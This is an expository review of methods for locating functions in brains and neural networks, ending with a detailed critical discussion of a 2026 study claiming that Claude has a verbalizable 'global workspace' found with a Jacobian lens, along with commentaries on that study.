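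In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often fail to update what follows from the new fact. For example, a model may place a landmark in a new city but still name the old country. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to edit. Edits to components that appeared to look up the fact held up better when the question changed form, and were harder to undo by further training, than edits to components picked mainly for their effect on the output. So location can help with editing, provided that researchers have identified what the component does and not just that it affects the answer.

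### How the parts depend on one another

The fourth principle concerns how several components are arranged, which experiments on one component at a time can't reveal. The table shows three ways two components, A and B, might contribute to a task. The numbers are invented losses of accuracy in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own share | 20 | 20 | 40 |
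| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A passes its result to B | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A researcher who removed only one part at a time would conclude that neither part matters in the second arrangement, and might count the same 40 points twice in the third.

*Methods matter*, a review of ways to disable parts of animals' brains, describes a real case close to the second row. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses one has only temporary trouble making these movements, but losing both causes lasting trouble.

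Timing can provide further evidence. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) studied mice that had to remember a planned movement briefly before making it. During the delay, the activity of cells in the front of the motor cortex, in both hemispheres, indicated which movement was coming. Each hemisphere might have maintained the plan independently, both might have held redundant copies, or each might have needed the other to maintain it.

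When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted, but the correct pattern returned soon after the silencing ended. The information must have come from somewhere else, which is evidence against two isolated stores. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay, so the other hemisphere was probably the source. They also cut the fibres between the hemispheres in some mice and found that each side could then maintain a plan alone. Together, these experiments show that the two sides are partly redundant and can correct each other, which no single experiment would have been enough to show.

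Attention heads in GPT-2 provide a comparable case. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and then describes John handing someone a drink, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, others that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead. Unlike the mouse's hemispheres, these backup heads did not have to restore anything in the heads they replaced. A researcher would have to remove both groups to measure how much the model depends on name-copying.

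### What stays the same

A correct account of one network's parts may still describe something peculiar to that network. Under the fifth principle, researchers should repeat the analysis under other conditions and check which parts of the explanation still hold. If the components change but the procedure they carry out doesn't, the procedure is the better thing to explain. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models of different sizes, or the same model at different points in training, used similar procedures with different components. The attention heads Trott tracked likewise emerged at a consistent time in training but in varying positions.

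A brain circuit can also produce the same behavior while working somewhat differently. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds in which researchers permanently muted many inhibitory cells in HVC. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned very close to the original, although some of the circuit's activity remained abnormal. Recovery showed that Nif was unnecessary, but it can't show the same for HVC, because these birds kept most of HVC.

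The procedure may vary too. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a proof that one procedure can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many procedures. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first and two looked for duplicates. They built each procedure into a transformer by hand and made 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 models were right at least 96 percent of the time, so it was hardly possible to tell them apart by their behavior alone.

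Their method compares whole sets of variants by their internal representations. A score of 1 means that two procedures can't be told apart from their representations. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with duplicate-finding procedures. On the sentences about John and Mary, the average score was 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families solve the task with different circuits. Locating the name-copying heads in GPT-2 therefore gives little reason to expect the same arrangement in Pythia, and even less in a brain.

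### Trying the methods on a microprocessor

Nobody fully understands how a brain or a large language model works, so it is hard to check whether these methods give right answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried several of them on a system that engineers understand completely, using a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari game console. They treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviors.

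They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others, and a subset of these stopped only one. The transistors in this subset are parts of simple, general circuits, such as those that add two digits, which only one game happened to need while starting up. The usual reasoning would wrongly label them *Donkey Kong* transistors or *Space Invaders* transistors.

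Other methods also found patterns that explain little about how the chip works. Some transistors switched on more often after pixels of a certain brightness, much as a visual cell responds more to certain stimuli, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has any direct connection with brightness. A method for finding how the parts influence one another got some connections right and others wrong. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These are real variables, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

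Jonas and Kording agree that conclusions about chips may not carry over to brains, but they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, no randomness, and no part that experimenters can't reach.

A method's failure on a known system shows that a positive result can't be trusted by itself. If a chip with no parts for particular games has transistors that only one game needs, then finding such a component in another system is weak evidence for a dedicated part. Whether the method would also fail on another system depends on why it failed on the chip. One reason was that a whole game is a poor unit of behavior, since starting it takes thousands of different operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The same problem applies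 to brains and language models, where a task such as answering questions also combines many operations.

Another cause may be specific to chips. About 44 percent of the transistors were each needed for every game, whereas brains and large networks usually keep working after losing any one cell or unit. The hand-built transformers of Sun and Toneva are a fairer test of methods meant for language models, because their procedures are known and they have the same kinds of parts as language models. They are still far simpler than a model that has learned from text.

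### Why double dissociations don't prove separate modules

If only *Donkey Kong* needed one transistor and only *Space Invaders* needed another, the two would show a double dissociation, because damaging either one would disrupt one game but not the other. Plaut and Shallice produced this pattern in a network without separate modules, though neuropsychologists have often taken it as strong evidence that two abilities depend on separate modules.

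It does rule out the simple alternative that both tasks draw on a single shared resource and one needs more of it. In that case, damage could impair the harder task and spare the easier one, but not the reverse. However, a system without separate modules can still produce the full pattern, even with only two units. Suppose the units, $a$ and $b$, are each 1 when healthy and 0 when damaged. The first task succeeds if $2a+b$ is at least 2, and the second if $a+2b$ is at least 2.

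| Damage | First task: $2a+b$ | Second task: $a+2b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (succeeds) | 3 (succeeds) |
| Unit $a$ | 1 (fails) | 2 (succeeds) |
| Unit $b$ | 2 (succeeds) | 1 (fails) |

Both units contribute to both tasks, but each task fails only when it loses the unit it relies on more. A more sensitive measurement would reveal the overlap, because damage lowers each total below 3 even when the task still succeeds. Researchers should therefore report how much each kind of damage weakens each task, and not only whether the task fails. Under Hu and colleagues' second and third principles, researchers would look for neurons whose changes have specific, predictable effects, and this pattern of failures alone doesn't identify them.

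### When the best examples mislead

Researchers commonly name an artificial neuron after the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) showed that these names can be misleading. The sentences that most activated a given neuron in the language model BERT often shared an obvious theme within one collection of text, but a different theme within another. Each collection covers only a narrow part of what people write, so its top sentences for a neuron tend to resemble one another whatever the neuron responds to in general.

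Even when the theme is right, the top examples are a tiny and unusual sample. Bau and colleagues found a unit that responded to airplanes although nobody had taught the network about them, and they tested it on a separate set of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of which were airplanes. A simple cutoff on the unit's activity separated airplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on other things. This is impressive for one unit. But if it is equally accurate on both, then among 1,000 photographs, one from each class, about 1.7 of the 2 airplanes and about 144 of the 998 other photographs would pass the cutoff, so nearly all the photographs that activate the unit this strongly would contain no airplane.

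The label "airplane detector" therefore describes what the unit does best, but it may badly misdescribe what the unit usually does. Two easy precautions are to look at examples from the whole range of a neuron's activity and to test the label on a different dataset. This error is more likely in experiments on people's brains, because there is only time to show a patient about a hundred pictures.

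### Checks for a claim about location

Suppose a researcher claims that 30 feedforward neurons in a language model carry the one when doing addition. When the model adds 47 and 38, these neurons supposedly detect that 7 plus 8 is more than 9, so that later components can add 1 to the tens. This claim predicts particular mistakes.

| Check | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|
| Record the neurons on new sums | They respond when the units add up to 10 or more, in every format the model can read |
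| Silence them during 47 + 38 | The answer changes from 85 to 75 |
| Silence them during 42 + 35 | The answer stays 77, because there is nothing to carry |
| Copy their activity from 47 + 38 into 42 + 35 | The answer changes from 77 to 87 |
| Silence 30 random neurons that are equally active | None of these changes occurs |

The copying test is the hardest to pass by accident, because many kinds of damage could make an answer wrong but few would add exactly ten to it. It also avoids the unnatural state that silencing can create, since the model itself produces the copied activity.

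The researcher should choose the neurons on one set of sums and run the tests on another, as Bau and colleagues did with their images. Replacing the neurons' activity with averages as well as zeros would show whether the result depends on how they are silenced. If silencing them has little effect, the claim isn't yet refuted, because other neurons may be compensating. The researcher could then look for neurons whose activity changes when the first group is silenced, and silence both groups. Running the same search on a small transformer with a hand-built carrying procedure, and on one that adds in some other way, would help test whether the search finds carrying neurons only where they exist.

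A claim about language models in general also requires repeating the tests on models from other training runs and families. The neurons will be in different positions in those models, and some models may not carry at all.

Some purposes require only part of this evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in a model's activity to an explanation of the computation. Being able to decode the property, including on new inputs, is enough for someone who only wants a warning when a model is working with large sums, but they would need to know what those neurons do if they wanted to repair the model's arithmetic by editing them.

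## A test case from 2026: the global workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that took its hypothesis from a theory of the brain and tested it by changing the activity inside language models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that Claude, the company's family of models, has a small set of internal representations that it can describe, hold in mind and reason with, and that most of its processing goes on without them. The researchers compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access, which is a person's ability to report a piece of information and use it freely. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

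### The theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized processors for tasks such as vision, language and movement. They work in parallel, largely in isolation, and without the person's awareness. A limited store, the workspace, holds a selected piece of information and broadcasts it to all the processors, so that any of them can use it. A driver can steer around a bend without thinking about it, but has to bring the route to mind to explain it to a passenger.

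Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which cells with long fibres carry the broadcast. These cells are found throughout the cortex but most densely in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal areas. Dehaene and Naccache summarize the evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three commentaries that Anthropic invited. When a stimulus is just strong enough for a person to notice, brain activity suddenly grows and spreads after about 250 milliseconds, a response they call ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only a local wave that soon dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold produces the large response on some trials and the small one on others. The workspace also holds very little at once, which is why people absorbed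 in one task can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit.

A transformer's residual stream is a shared channel, where every layer can read whatever earlier layers have added. This availability alone is therefore not evidence of a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues had to show that later components use one part of the stream more widely, and for different purposes, than the rest.

### How the Jacobian lens works

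Gurnee and colleagues began with the property that researchers most often use to identify conscious access in people, the ability to report information. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines the equivalent in a language model as information that the model does not output but could if asked. To find such information, they developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Take the residual stream's vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to this vector affects the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers averaged these matrices over pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts:

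$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

To read an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final vector into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the usual rescaling, $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

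Averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model happens to use it. Suppose a small push along one direction changes the scores of three words as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A question about homes | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A story about fear | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The average shows that the direction means "spider", though from the first prompt alone it would seem to mean "eight". An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the model's last step directly to the middle layers, as if they used the same directions as the final layer. It gives similar results in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

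Each token has a J-lens vector in each layer, given by a row of $W_UJ_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap, as features do in superposition, and a mixture of enough of them can produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of positive multiples of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the closest match that such a sum can give, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

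This definition doesn't depend on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates, because the J-lens vectors would rotate with the stream. The lens's dependence on the vocabulary is a more serious limitation. "Photosynthesis" takes more than one token, so the lens can show only the fragment "phot". The lens also gives an unordered list, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell how the model relates them.

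### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of two concepts' J-lens vectors an activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and none of "ant" ends up with none of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

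Swapping the intermediate concept "spider" took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer "eight", so the model seems to identify the animal first and use it to find the number of legs. If the first swap worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer, rather than by changing an intermediate step, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

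Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activation. The researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average across all concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

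| Part swapped | Share of the vector's variance | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 85–90% | 6% |

Most of what a conventional method would call the concept's representation thus had little effect on the answer, and nearly all of that effect passed through the J-space. The difference was larger still when the model only had to name something it had thought of. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five outputs on 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5 percent.

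To test for broadcast, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions about one concept. With "China" swapped in for "France", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that a single edit could not have changed all the answers if each type of question used its own stored version of the country. This is a good argument for countries, where 42 of 48 swaps worked, but only 76 of all 192 swaps worked, and none of the 48 that used number words did. (Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101.) Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may be a poor match for the directions it uses. The lens can detect numbers in other settings. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49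 reached the top of the lens's list in that order, from earlier to later layers.

### What the model does without the J-space

Global workspace theory implies that well-practiced tasks don't need the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in various languages and several tasks that depended on the language. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

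| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so someone who only read the lens would have wrongly concluded that all the tasks relied on it. However, the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so Claude could have picked up the language from the unchanged passage, through attention, when it continued the text.

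A second experiment is less open to this objection because its swap covered every position. Claude read text with lines of a fixed width. When it continued the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. A swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and Claude answered "46", or "65" after the swap. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. The model therefore keeps a count that it can use for line breaks without the J-space, and brings the count into the J-space when a question requires it.

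The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage and recognizing acceptable grammar. Its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the vectors were removed across the widest range of layers. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

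Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible tasks, but another division fits nearly as well. In most of the spared tasks, the answer is one of a few given options or is already in the text, while in most of the impaired ones, the model must produce words that the prompt doesn't contain. TriviaQA, a quiz that asks for facts without offering options, was among the impaired tasks, although Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The researchers avoided removing any word the model was about to say next. But the lens also picks out words the model may say later, so the ablation could have removed words it was preparing for the rest of a summary or sonnet.

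### How much the J-space holds

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active beyond what chance would produce. Together they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations. Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 would be a lot for a human workspace, since most estimates of working memory capacity are three or four items.

The number of separate ideas is much smaller. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read were present at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared once Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens could show only as many animal names. When the list changed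 from animals to colors, the animal names disappeared from the lens within a few words.

These limits apply to what the lens can detect. The second commentary is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. They warn that the model's real workspace, if it has one, may contain concepts with no single-token name. The lens would miss those concepts, making the workspace's capacity look smaller than it is.

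### Where the model departs from the theory

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark and see close parallels in function. The contents of the J-space are few, reportable, available for many purposes and more important for deliberate reasoning than for routine work. But Dehaene and Naccache also describe large differences in mechanism. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long fibers, whereas the J-space consists of directions spread across the same units that carry everything else in the stream. They suggest looking for a similar code of overlapping vectors in the prefrontal cortex, though they expect the brain's physical limits favored dedicated cells. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously.

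The brain's workspace also depends on loops that keep information active, and a transformer has no such loops within a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, but they think a transformer may partly compensate for it, because successive layers can carry out successive steps and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass.

Butlin and colleagues are more concerned about what the workspace is supposed to connect. They separate three claims of increasing strength:

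- Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, with a limited store that broadcasts to a set of specialized modules.

They find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the second suggestive. The evidence for the third is incomplete because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules. In the theory, broadcasting means sending information to every module, so without modules it is unclear what "global" means. The specialized neurons that Han and colleagues found in other language models don't fill this gap, because a set of neurons that grammar depends on need not be a processor that works on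 its own until it receives a broadcast.

Gurnee and colleagues do have evidence that later components respond unusually strongly to the J-space. In the middle layers, feedforward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplify the directions that single neurons write. Some attention heads also seem to specialize in carrying J-space contents from one token position to another. In one experiment, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while Claude read a question, then asked whether it had noticed an injected thought. Removing the most specialized 1 percent of heads in the middle layers lowered the rate at which Claude named the concept from 54 to 9 percent, while removing the same number of random heads did not lower it.

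The result for feedforward blocks is less impressive than it looks, because the lens selects directions by their effect on later outputs. Butlin and colleagues note that directions chosen this way should be unusually influential even if each affects outputs by a different route. They consider the attention heads more relevant to whether there is a unified stream, but the published scores are averages, so each head may carry only part of the J-space.

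### An independent replication

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, wrote the third commentary and tried the method on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He divides the study into four claims: that models have an internal space where they store intermediate results, that the J-lens finds this space better than the logit lens does, that the J-lens is useful in practice, and that the space is like a global workspace. He accepts the first two, is partly persuaded of the third, and gives no strong opinion on the fourth, which he finds the least interesting.

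Nanda reports replicating the core claims, but the individual results were mixed. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak effect on what Qwen reported. The model also responded to instructions to hold something in mind, and tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. In two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The same result would appear if the model took no intermediate step and the vector for "France" just resembled the vector for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Even so, the two-step experiment, which best supports internal reasoning in Claude, is among those with the weakest outside confirmation.

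Nanda also explains, without mentioning the brain, why a model should have such a space. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass, a model has to represent 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next. When a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it looks up "basketball" whether or not a question about sport follows. Many later circuits might need that fact, so it is efficient for all of them to read it from the same direction. The argument doesn't imply that these directions should be close to those for output tokens, and Nanda is surprised that they are.

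### Could the claim have turned out false?

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel objects to the method in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. Scientists usually find out what a person is conscious of by asking. If a theory holds that consciousness *is* whatever a system can report, the prediction and the measurement come from the same source and always match, so no experiment could refute the theory. Hoel argues that the J-lens has this flaw because it measures how strongly an activation influences what the model will say. On this view, "broadcast" means only that later layers tend to use reportable information. Hoel also points out that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, shows much of the same structure.

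This is a strong objection to using the J-space as a test for consciousness, but a weaker one to the claim that Claude reasons with the representations it can report. Some results follow almost automatically from the method, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that a lens built from effects on output was bound to have some connection with verbal report. But a model could have kept its intermediate steps in one set of directions and its reportable conclusions in another, and then swapping "spider" for "ant" would have left the answer at 8. The 48 failures with number words show that the experiments could give a negative result.

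Hoel's objection about the layers is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues compared the similarities among J-lens vectors in each pair of layers, much as researchers compare a model's similarity table with a brain's. In Sonnet 4.5 they found three blocks of layers, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. They admit that they drew the boundary between workspace and motor layers "somewhat post-hoc", and that the transitions are more gradual in some models. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of several open models, which showed no clear division into three, although it was not an exact replication. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. The three blocks may therefore be specific to one model, but the results of the swaps don't depend on them.

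### What the brain theory predicted

Every result described so far would stand even if neuroscientists abandoned global workspace theory, because the experiments changed Claude's activity and measured its answers without relying on any fact about the brain. The theory's contribution must be in what it led people to look for. It gave Gurnee and colleagues a list of properties to test once they had found the reportable representations, including that routine tasks would not need those representations. Nanda's argument from efficiency gives a reason to expect shared directions for intermediate results, but it doesn't so clearly predict that Claude would keep a character count out of the J-space until someone asked for it.

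The clearest predictions came from Dehaene and Naccache, who proposed several tests after reading an early draft and marked which results arrived later. They had objected that the draft didn't show ignition, and suggested presenting a stimulus at different strengths to see whether it entered the J-space all at once. Anthropic tried something similar by replacing the vector for a country's name with a blend of two countries,

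$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A,$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers shifted smoothly from country B to country A. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. With evenly balanced blends, individual trials tended to favor one country or the other, as the theory predicts for a stimulus at the threshold.

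This is weaker support than it seems, because activity outside the J-space also jumped, only slightly later and less sharply. Hoel describes the effect as the model committing to an interpretation, which is unsurprising when the input is ambiguous. The experiment also differs from the original proposal because it blended two strong inputs to test which one dominates, while ignition in people concerns whether a weak stimulus enters the workspace at all.

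A second prediction was that holding one thing in mind should interfere with holding another. Claude copied a sentence while thinking about two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and the two appeared together about as often as expected by chance. When one task was mental arithmetic, the concept and the computed answer appeared at the same token only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control. The answer appeared somewhere in the response on 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when Claude did the arithmetic alone. So there is some competition, but milder than the human bottleneck.

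Psychologists sometimes ask people to avoid the response that a cue suggests, on the theory that this takes conscious control. In a third test, Claude read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either France or a different country. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing an unrelated country's vector had a much smaller effect. This would be hard to explain if the lens merely found words the model was about to say, because removing such a word should make Claude less likely to say it.

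Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on conditioning, in which people seem to need awareness to link two events separated by a gap. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determined the last, and the number of words between them varied. Early results suggest that suppressing the J-space does more harm when the gap is longer. If this holds up, the brain theory predicted the result for a reason that doesn't apply to the model. People have to keep the first event active across the gap, but a transformer can access the first word directly through attention.

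### Tests that could count against the analogy

The division between automatic and flexible tasks most needs a test that it could fail. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't. With that definition, no result could contradict the theory. Researchers could instead ask psychologists to sort tasks in advance, using evidence on which ones people can do while distracted, and then measure which tasks the model does worse on when the J-space is suppressed. They would need to include tasks that require new words but little thought, and tasks that require thought but only a choice between given options. If the model did worse on tasks that require new words, regardless of how much thought they require, the comparison with human awareness would lose much of its support.

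Another test would be to train Claude heavily on one kind of two-step question. People gradually stop having to think about a skill as they master it. If the same is true of Claude, it should come to depend less on the J-space when answering that kind of question, but as much as before when answering other kinds.

To test for ignition, Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a picture at gradually increasing contrast to a model that accepts images. Their theory predicts that the picture's subject will enter the J-space suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly. A smooth rise in both would count against the analogy, as would an equally sudden jump everywhere.

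The evidence for broadcast needs a fairer comparison. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with random directions and with the directions that neurons write, but chose neither for a strong effect on the output. A better control would be directions that influence later outputs as much as J-lens vectors do but don't correspond to any word. If feedforward blocks amplified those directions equally, the tenfold difference would result from how the lens selects its vectors and would not be a sign that Claude has a workspace.
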